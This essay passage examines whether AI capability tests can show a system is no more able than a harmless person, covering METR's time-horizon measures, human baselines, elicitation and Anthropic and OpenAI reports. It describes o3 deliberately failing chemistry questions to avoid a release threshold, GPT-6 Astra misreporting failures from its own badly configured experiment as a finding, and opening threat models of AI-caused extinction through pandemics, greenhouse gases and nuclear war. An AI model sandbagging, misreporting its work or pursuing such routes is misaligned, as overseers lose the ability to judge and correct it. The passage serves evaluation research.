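- **Pandemics** were a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the system would have to reach them too.
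- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the system would have to get a few hundred million tonnes produced without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer judges overall that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The team also concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. The first is a goal rather than an ability, so no capability test could rule it out. Habryka and the first commenter disagreed about the fourth.

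The study gives little support to premise 1, because extinction is so much worse than the catastrophes that laws and company policies describe. In Vermeer's example, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That would not count as extinction in the study, but the death toll would be over a thousand times the recorded toll of COVID-19. The nuclear case also assumes that the system can launch the weapons, which would be the hardest step for a person with a laptop. A system that could not survive without people might be unable to finish off humanity, but it could still start a nuclear war.

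## When an AI system counts as no better than a person

The second premise of the ceiling argument is that the AI system does no better than the reference person on any task in the tests. Testers can check this premise directly by giving the person and the system the same tasks, whereas nobody can safely test whether a person is able to cause a catastrophe. The result depends on whom the testers recruit and how they run the comparison.

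### How testers make a human baseline

Suppose four database administrators move the library catalogue from the earlier example, this time with no time limit. Three succeed, after two, three and eight hours, and the fourth gives up after ten. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for three times, the cube root of their product), according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which makes this a 3.6-hour task. Under a six-hour limit, the eight-hour attempt would have counted as a failure, and the task's length would have dropped to 2.4 hours. If the testers had instead counted the person who gave up as needing at least ten hours, the length would have been at least 4.7 hours. The highest of these estimates is nearly double the lowest, although the people and the task are the same.

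The results also depend on whom METR recruits. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top hundred universities. But they are new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks an expert who knows the project would probably be faster. METR also uses different people for different kinds of task, and those who attempt the software tasks have more experience than the others. The "human" in these results is therefore a composite of several specialists, while the ceiling argument depends on a comparison with a single person.

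Someone who earns the same for giving up on a twelve-hour task as for finishing it may well give up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, reports that METR has generally played down its data on how often people succeed, because the participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks.

The tools people use can greatly change a human baseline. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI system. If the reference person is supposed to be unaided, testers also have to prevent participants from using AI, because otherwise the baseline would measure what a person can do with an AI system's help.

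Evaluators usually test few people because skilled work is expensive. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR typically collects about four attempts per task. If three of four administrators succeed, the true success rate among administrators could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Pooling many tasks reduces uncertainty about the average across tasks, but premise 2 concerns every task.

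Many published baselines leave out these details. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a checklist to review how 115 human baselines were designed, carried out and reported. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI systems robustly. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 tests for systems that answer questions about images. Only 49 of the reports had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists what developers should disclose: the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI system's.

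Wei and colleagues are concerned that weak human baselines make it too easy to claim that models are "super-human". For the ceiling argument, the dangerous errors are those that make people look better than they are, such as hidden AI help or reporting only the best of many attempts. A system could then appear to be under the ceiling when it is really above it. Underestimating people is safer, because if bored or underpaid recruits score below their real ability, a system that scores no higher than they did is also no better than they are at their best. An evaluator who borrows a baseline from a paper about superhuman performance should therefore check whether its errors overstate or understate human ability.

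### METR's 2024 protocol

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for judging whether an AI system could carry out harmful projects by itself. The protocol shows how evaluators can use human working time to set a safety threshold. It was meant to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars.

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6, by how long a person needs. Level k contains tasks that take between 4^k and 4^(k+1) minutes, so each level covers times four times as long as the one below. Testers then calculate a score in four steps:

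1. Run the system on each task, several times if necessary, and work out its success rate.
2. Average the success rates of the tasks in each level.
3. Add up the seven averages to get a total, L.
4. Convert the total to hours with the formula H = 4^L / 60.

The formula can be understood through a hypothetical system that completes every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 and nothing harder. Its total is 3, and 4^3 is 64 minutes, the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Real systems fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones, so for them H is the point at which those failures and successes balance.

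METR's first worked example is a system that completes all the tasks in level 0, 94% in level 1, 80% in level 2, 50% in level 3 and 10% in level 4. Its total is 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.34. The score is 4^3.34, or about 102 minutes (1.7 hours). The table shows this profile beside two others from the protocol.

| Level | Time a person needs | Example of a task | 1.7-hour profile | 2.8-hour profile | 8.2-hour profile |
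|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a quick research question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small programming error | 94% | 70% | 97% |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a Linux server | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Work out what a hidden function does | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine learning paper | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate transactions in payment data | 0% | 30% | 0% |
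| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that builds a botnet | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Total L | | | 3.34 | 3.7 | 4.47 |

A botnet is a network of hijacked machines like Mirai, so the hardest example is close to what Jha and his friends did.

The system with the 2.8-hour score completes 30% of the week-long tasks (level 5) and 20% of the month-long tasks (level 6). The system with the 8.2-hour score completes none of either, although its score makes it look far more capable. The lower-scoring system is therefore more worrying if the concern is a long hacking project. In a footnote, METR tells evaluators to treat the 2.8-hour profile as a red flag and to assume that its overall score is misleading. The 20% figure is shaky, because the top two levels contained only one or two tasks.

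This is possible because the sum gives every level equal weight. Completing an extra ten percentage points of the tasks at any one level multiplies H by 4^0.1, or about 1.15, whether those tasks take a quarter of an hour or a month. Suppose another system completes 100%, 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the tasks from level 0 to level 6. Its total is 2.9 and its score is 56 minutes, even though it sometimes completes month-long tasks.

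That invented score would fall just inside the protocol's most reassuring range. METR believed that a system that scored below one hour on the protocol was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. That estimate covered the risk from keeping, using or releasing the model, and from building a successor with up to four times the effective computing power. METR called the threshold very conservative and said it could not yet defend a fuller scheme linking scores to precautions. It also expected evaluators to examine the pattern of successes, a check that would probably catch the 56-minute system.

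The one-hour bound covers only harm that AI systems carry out by themselves, including by hiring or manipulating people. A model that gave people the missing knowledge for a weapon could score badly on the tests and still be dangerous. METR acknowledged that this was also true of a model that knew nothing about software engineering but was very good at every other skill. It gave priority to the software-heavy tests because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general, so the bound depends on that forecast.

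There is a reasonable case for averaging over attempts instead of counting one success as enough, because most of the tasks were routine jobs that a system would need to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. If a plan needs twenty such jobs in a row and the system has a 90% chance of completing each, the plan works about 12% of the time. With a 10% chance per job, it practically never works. METR accepted that this reasoning doesn't apply to dangers where one success in many attempts would be enough to cause harm.

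In its protocol, METR told testers to let the system spend at least twice as much on computing as a person's labour on the same task would cost. It conceded that a system that succeeded only at a much higher price could still be concerning. "No better than a person" therefore means no better at a given price, and someone determined to cause harm may be willing to pay twenty times as much.

H is not the working time of an equally able human. A person who completed every task would score 4^7 / 60, or about 273 hours. Someone who completed 80% of the tasks at every level would score only about 39 hours, even though that person can usually finish a month-long job. An evaluator can compare this person with an AI system only by giving both the same tasks and calculating both scores. The one-hour bound didn't require that comparison. It was METR's judgement of the score below which nobody needed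 to worry about a system, and it was far below professional performance.

### Time horizons and current results

The figures that METR publishes for new models today come from a different calculation. For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs, measured in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian give its form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

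Here α reflects how capable the system is, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. At that point the left-hand side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 8 and β = 1, the horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same system would complete about 73% of tasks half that long and 27% of tasks twice that long.

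The time horizon and the 2024 score are both in hours and can be close, but they are different quantities, so plotting them on one graph as if they were the same would be misleading. A time horizon also shares some of the 2024 score's weaknesses. The 1.7-hour and 2.8-hour profiles both complete half the tasks that take one to four hours, so the 50% point alone would barely distinguish them.

A system can also average 50% by always completing some tasks and never completing others. METR describes this pattern in GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may well beat the typical professional on the tasks it always completes. A time horizon can't show whether it does, because METR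 calculates a task's length from the people who succeeded and doesn't count how many failed.

If only 40% of professionals finish a set of thirty-hour tasks, a system that finishes 45% outperforms them, but its time horizon on these tasks is still below thirty hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing AI systems with people's actual success rates on tasks of each length, even though the human data are imperfect, and that is the right comparison for premise 2.

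The estimates also depend on analysts' choices. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be about four hours, or 23. The higher figure would exceed the 20 hours that METR used in its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The speed of progress is much less sensitive, since the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every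 variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put that doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest time horizon has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours now. METR needed new, harder tasks to measure these longer horizons because the old ones had become too easy. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

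The best models are far above one hour, even after allowing for the different calculation and all these sources of error, so the 2024 bound no longer applies to them. In the update's coding results, models usually match or beat skilled people, which also counts against premise 2.

### Coding tests and office work

AI systems do less well on tests of everyday office work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The tasks required the models to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.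 Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake when they take failure on a badly set up test as proof that a system cannot do something.

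In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and again none met the standard for an employee. But the gap can narrow. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the earlier test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

These findings are compatible with METR's because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can usually score the answers, while much of Epoch's work involves picking up an unstated style from examples or deciding what matters. METR itself has found that AI systems do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has seen a similar gap, with its models doing less well on jobs its employees assign than on the easier, more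 checkable tasks in METR's original collection.

Naam (2026) estimates the size of this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, time horizons based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the METR figures from a general index of AI ability and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Still, they make it hard to believe that a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks means a 27-hour horizon on any work a company might assign.

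Epoch's result gives premise 2 of the ceiling argument much less support than it seems to. Epoch's 100% mark is a standard for acceptable work, which can be higher than what a typical person achieves on a first draft. An employer would also reject a cluttered chart for reasons that would hardly matter to someone who wanted to do damage. Most importantly, premise 2 has to hold for every task, so failures at office work don't cancel successes at coding.

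### Above people in some skills and below them in others

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. It still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick finds these gaps harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so one model might manage minutes of work in some fields and days in others.

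People who call such a system "roughly human-level" are averaging over its skills, which isn't valid in the ceiling argument. If the system is better at coding but the person has better judgement, neither is at least as good as the other at everything, and mathematicians call their two lists of scores incomparable. We can then say whether the system is better or worse than the person overall only after deciding what purpose to judge them for.

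Incomparability becomes more likely as the number of skills grows. Suppose a system beats 20% of professionals at each of ten skills, and that being good at one skill doesn't make a professional any more likely to be good at another. The chance that a randomly chosen professional matches or beats the system at all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the system beats half of professionals at each skill, the chance is about 0.1%. People who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, so the true chances are probably higher. But if the system beats everyone at even one skill, there is no reference person, however bad the system is at the other nine.

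An evaluator might instead make the weaker claim that a system's weakest skill may limit the harm it can do. For example, if every route to catastrophe needed good judgement over several weeks, and the system had worse judgement than some harmless person, its excellent coding might not matter.

This argument could work for a particular threat that experts understand well. To work in general, it has to show that every route to catastrophic harm needs the weak skill and that other strengths can't make up for it, but they often can. For example, a system that is poor at judging which of fifty programs will work can write and run all fifty. The weakness may also be temporary, so a safety argument based on it might be correct today and out of date within a year. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago, and now rates newer models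 such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

This unevenness also makes human working time a less reliable measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people about two minutes and those that took thirty. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The measure can be even less reliable outside software. On tasks that involve understanding videos, METR found little connection between how long people took and how often AI systems succeeded. In such a field, a system's failure at hour-long tasks gives little reason to expect it to fail at day-long ones.

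### Tasks that are too long or too hard for people

A task can have a human baseline only if people can do it. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, for instance because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. An expert can sensibly estimate that a task should take about twenty hours, but premise 2 depends on how often people would complete the task, and the estimate doesn't show that.

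A worse problem is that a collection of tasks people have completed can't include any that the system can do and no person can. Such tasks would be the clearest counterexamples to premise 2. Testers who look for a human baseline before testing the system will therefore tend to miss the abilities in which it most exceeds people. STREAM allows tests without human baselines, but the developer then has to explain why a human comparison wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and offer another reference point. This is good practice for reporting results, but the ceiling argument depends on a comparison with a person, which another reference point doesn't provide.

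Long tasks are hard to test on people, even when people can do them. Suppose professionals cost $100 an hour, about the hourly equivalent of the $200,000 salary in METR's bounty. Four attempts at a 27-hour task would cost $10,800. Four attempts at a 128-hour task, the typical length in the protocol's top level, would cost $51,200, and twenty such tasks would cost about a million dollars. Testers would also have to pay for any failed attempts on top of this. Each 128-hour attempt takes more than three working weeks, during which people fall ill, lose interest or take other jobs.

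A million dollars is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and time is the tighter constraint. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best models take a little over seven months to catch up with a collection whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon. Designing the tasks, finding people to do them and waiting for them to finish can take much of that time. Nguyen and Fithian write that it seems difficult to extend the measure beyond the current longest tasks, which take people about thirty hours. They add that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is not guaranteed to stay the same on longer tasks.

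Testers could let people use AI systems when measuring the human baseline. More people would then finish the tasks, they would finish faster, and their success would prove that the tasks are possible. That might be good enough for a milestone claim, but it changes the ceiling argument's reference person, who would no longer be working unaided. Premise 1 would then have to be that a person with a capable AI system cannot cause a catastrophe, which is close to what the evaluator set out to prove.

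## Whether failing a test shows that a system is unable

Even when a system scores lower than a well-chosen reference person in a fair comparison, the ceiling argument still requires that the system could not have scored higher. An able system can get a low score if the testers fail to draw out its ability, if the test differs from the task people fear, or if the system holds back on purpose.

### Weak elicitation

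CyberSecEval 2 is a collection of tests in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. In its first published results, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, known as scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case to show how far a test result can understate a model's ability. An evaluator who had compared the 5% with a student's score could easily have concluded that the student's ability was a safe upper limit on the model's.

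A system that fails a test on one attempt sometimes succeeds when given several. In 2025, Google DeepMind recalculated a model's score on its test of AI research ability to allow several attempts instead of one, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

Safety training can also hide a model's ability. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score poorly on a weapons test because it declines to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes this problem in the biology tests. Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had no safeguards.

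In March 2024, METR published guidelines for deciding which failures testers should count against a system. In the library example, a bug might cut off the end of the instructions. METR calls this a spurious failure, and testers should either fix it and rerun the task or count the run as a pass. If the system instead loses track of what it decided about earlier records, and there is no obvious fix, the failure is real. Testers should try to fix such failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count against the system. Other failures are trade-offs. For example, a system might check each record so carefully that it exhausts its budget, but telling it to work faster could make it do worse on a different task.

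These rules can change a score a lot. Suppose the system passes four runs of ten, and four of its six failures come from the cut-off instructions. Counting those as passes would double its score to eight. METR also suggested that outsiders read the failed runs to check the testers' classifications, and that another team later try to beat the result. It called its recommendations informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment. The method depends on testers recognising easy fixes, and the 5% result suggests that they sometimes miss them.

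### Tests that differ from the real task

The safe tasks that evaluators substitute for the real act may not require the same abilities. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, models design DNA fragments related to dangerous viruses, and a program scores the designs on five criteria. Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one of ten viruses. Anthropic's threshold for even low concern was all ten, so the model appears to have failed by a wide margin.

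Anthropic writes that the test's scoring may reject some approaches that could work and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. The company increasingly doubts that the results show much about whether the designs would work in reality, and it intends to drop the test. A failure on such a test, like a pass, is therefore weak evidence of what a system can do.

Another of the company's tests has the opposite problem, because a model can evidently answer questions about laboratory work well without being good at that work. On a set of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. But experts who worked through whole scenarios with the model found that it made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures, and none rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist.

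Giving a person and a system the same test supports the ceiling argument only if the test tracks real ability equally well in both. A quiz would underrate a virologist who knows little outside one speciality but runs an excellent laboratory, and it would overrate a model that knows a bit of everything but plans badly. The argument fails in the reverse case, where a test underrates the model compared with the person. This could happen if the test required the system to click through web pages designed for people, when an attacker could let it write programs instead.

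Evaluators try to close this gap with longer and more realistic exercises, like the expert scenarios. These cost more, and their results depend on the rater. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a zero.

### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging." OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published an example in September 2025. During a chemistry test, OpenAI's model o3 came across a document indicating that the company would not release models that scored too high. In its written reasoning, o3 decided to get some answers wrong, and it did. The researchers had built the situation to see whether a model would do this, so the example shows that sandbagging is possible but not that it is common.

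Sandbagging is harder to correct for than weak elicitation. Extra attempts and better tools help a system that is trying to succeed, but a sandbagging system can fail every time, so a hundred failures may be no more informative than one. Such a system would also have the most reason to fail on dangerous tasks, where a wrong test result matters most.

The usual remedy is further training. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red team members complete the test tasks themselves and then train the system on their solutions. If the system already has the ability, a little training should be enough to bring it out. They call this the gold standard for inability arguments, but they list ways it could go wrong. The system might be able to do the task only by a method that the solutions don't use. There may be too few solutions, or the training may not work well. A sufficiently advanced system might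 also resist the training.

Another limit, according to Barnett and Thiergart, is that nobody can write example solutions for a task that no person can do. This is a serious problem for the ceiling argument, because training a system on a person's solutions is a good test of whether it can reach that person's level, but not of whether it can exceed that level.

As METR recommends, testers can also try their whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. If testers can't recover the hidden ability without the password, their procedure would probably miss a real case too. Success is less conclusive, because a model that deliberately hides an ability may do so differently.

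The evidence from models now on sale is mostly reassuring but incomplete. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging. The helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Leftover refusal habits could explain these lapses without any intention to mislead. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

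### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on ability as long as evaluators infer ability from behaviour. They see no principled way to tell whether an evaluation has elicited a system's best performance, so more training, better scaffolding or a new way of using the model might always turn a failure into a success. The system may also learn while it works, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a task might complete the whole task after reading the right manual.

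As with the choice of tasks, they think the problem is less severe for misuse. A human attacker can use only the abilities they can draw out of the system, so evaluators who are better at drawing them out than any attacker could get a usable limit. Evaluators may have advantages such as access to versions without safeguards, but they would lose these if somebody stole the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. A system acting by itself, however, might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered.

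A short calculation shows what is at issue. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has the ability, and let m be the probability that a system with the ability fails the test anyway. If a system without the ability always fails, then after a failure the probability that the system has the ability is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability that a system is able, p, is 50% before the test. If the test misses one in ten able systems (m = 10%), a failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If it misses half of them, the probability falls only to 33%, and if it misses nine in ten, to 47%. A failure can therefore be strong evidence of inability if m is small. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is in effect that nobody knows m, because evaluators learn of a miss only when somebody later gets a better result from the same model.

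Clymer and colleagues defend inability arguments for cases in which p is already tiny. They recommend testing systems on parts of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it, to see how far they are from being dangerous. GPT-2 would do so badly on these tests that m hardly matters. If the probability that it could cause a catastrophe is one in a million before a test, a failed test leaves it at one in a million or less, however bad the test is. Barnett and Thiergart's "cannot" is too strong for such a system. But most of the reassurance comes from GPT-2's general weakness, and testing the dangerous ability itself adds little.

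The margin by which a system falls short of a dangerous level of ability can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose that only systems with a time horizon above 20 hours could be dangerous. A system with a horizon of ten minutes is below that threshold by a factor of 120. Scaffolding that tripled its horizon would still leave it below by a factor of 40. Without the scaffolding, new models would take about two years to go from ten minutes to 20 hours at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. A system with a horizon of ten hours is below the threshold by a factor of only two. The same scaffolding would raise its horizon to 30 hours, and new models would reach 20 hours in 3.6 months without it. METR's one-hour bound also relied on a large margin.

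Clymer and colleagues accept that this defence weakens as systems improve. For systems stronger than GPT-2, they find it hard to rule out that new scaffolding could make a model dangerous after its release. They also expect that any system able to automate half the cognitive work in a major economy, by economic value, would have some of the dangerous abilities the tests are meant to detect. The strongest models of late 2026 have little or no margin left in programming and cyberattacks, so Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion holds in practice for those skills.

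In an early 2025 call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy took a position between these, writing that evaluations should aim for reliable upper bounds "within available budgets". An evaluator might claim, for example, that nobody spending less than $100,000 could get a certain model to break into a well-defended network. This is easier to establish than the model's absolute limit, and it fits the threat from human attackers with known resources. To support the claim, evaluators would have to know how quickly extra spending on elicitation stops improving results, which Open Philanthropy listed as an open question. The claim would also stop being valid when a new technique made elicitation cheaper.

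### Tests nearly as hard as the feared act

Most tests in use in 2024 were much easier than the acts they stood in for. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that it is reassuring when a model fails an easy test, but that passing one shows very little, since a model can answer questions about weapons without being able to guide anyone through making one. As models begin to pass such tests, the results stop being reassuring but aren't a clear warning either.

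Karnofsky proposed working backwards from "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could in principle run and use within about a year. In one, a model would guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. In another, the kind of security specialists a moderately resourced state employs would use a model to attempt difficult attacks on consenting organisations, then disclose how they succeeded.

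Passing a limit eval would not prove that a model was dangerous, because success under controlled conditions may not carry over to the real world. But developers would have no harder test left to run, so Karnofsky argues that they should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. Limit evals also help developers interpret tests that are easier to run. If a model would have to pass an easier test in order to pass the limit eval, then failing the easier test is evidence that it would fail the limit eval too.

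A limit eval closely resembles the feared act, so in that respect failing it is better evidence of inability than failing many easy tasks. In other respects it is often worse evidence. A system that passes every easier test and fails only the limit eval may be just short of success, which leaves almost no margin of safety. Testers can also run only a few attempts. After three failures, they can be 95% confident only that the system's success rate is below 63%. After a hundred failures on a test that is easier to repeat, the limit is about 3%. Failing true prerequisites many times and by a wide margin is stronger evidence of inability than failing any single hard test. However, the strongest models no longer fail many of the easy tasks.

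Comparing a system with a reference person also adds little in limit evals. Someone who could not cause a catastrophe would probably fail a test that is nearly as hard as causing one. If the system also failed, both would score zero, and an evaluator would learn no more from the comparison than from the system's failure alone. If the person passed, the evaluator would have reason to doubt that the person was harmless and would have to look for another upper limit.

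### What company reports explain

A failed test supports a safety claim only if the developer explains which score would have been worrying. Critics complained that the model reports companies published in the first half of 2025 often left this out. On three of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat the expert baseline. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results put o3 below that threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant.

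METR made a related criticism of a more detailed document, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, though the claim could still be true.

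Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop. The list would take developers little effort and would be useful even in a country unwilling to order a halt.

Anthropic has partly addressed these criticisms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months that gives the company's reasoning and conclusions on each threat as well as the test results. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer must also assess that reasoning. The September system card states which scores the company considers notable, such as anything above 0.80 on two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them. However, the link between a score of 0.80 and real help for an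 attacker is still a matter of judgement.

Anthropic also prepared a *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, partly to avoid relying on the subjective judgements that had troubled the company. Applying the stricter standard was easier than proving that the model fell below the threshold for it.

### After the prediction of early 2025

Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR said that companies had been relying implicitly on low scores to justify releasing their models. But models were quickly reaching high scores on new tests. They reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release. On a test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions,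 OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% two months after the test came out, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access.

For help with known biological weapons, the prediction came true within months at two leading companies. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone who had basic training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. That spring, Google DeepMind still argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to give such help, because it did not "consistently or completely" get people through the most difficult stages. In August, the company added safeguards to a stronger version, Deep Think, which had reached one of the company's early-warning levels.

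By 2026, Anthropic was saying that safeguards allowed it to release its best models. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the launch announcement of June 9, 2026, warned that people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. A weaker model therefore answers queries on some topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology queries, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 9, 2026, also says that safeguards in cybersecurity and biology made it possible to offer Fable to everyone.

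OpenAI stopped using inability as a safety argument for cyberattacks when it judged that Astra had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework, dated April 2025, requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development.

Developers can still argue that a system is unable to do harder tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists whom a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic also judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's own researchers, especially senior ones, and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress.

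The wording of the threshold for novel weapons has helped keep this argument in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant help without meeting the new definition, so finding that a model is below the threshold rules out less than it used to. Anthropic doesn't rely on that finding alone, since it also gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded biology safeguards it had applied to Mythos 5.

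Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through a sequence of arguments as systems improved. They compared an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond, which is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or chooses not to steal (trustworthiness). In practice, developers have combined the arguments. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes seven main claims besides the one about covert capabilities, most of them about how likely the models are to misbehave and whether safeguards would limit the harm.

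METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. A comparison with human performance is evidence about means only. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining that recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain how models would behave.

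## Many copies working together

Even if tests correctly show that a system is no better than the reference person at anything, the ceiling argument still needs its fourth premise, that the system as people use it has no advantage that one person lacks. But anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model, which nobody can do with a person.

### Four advantages

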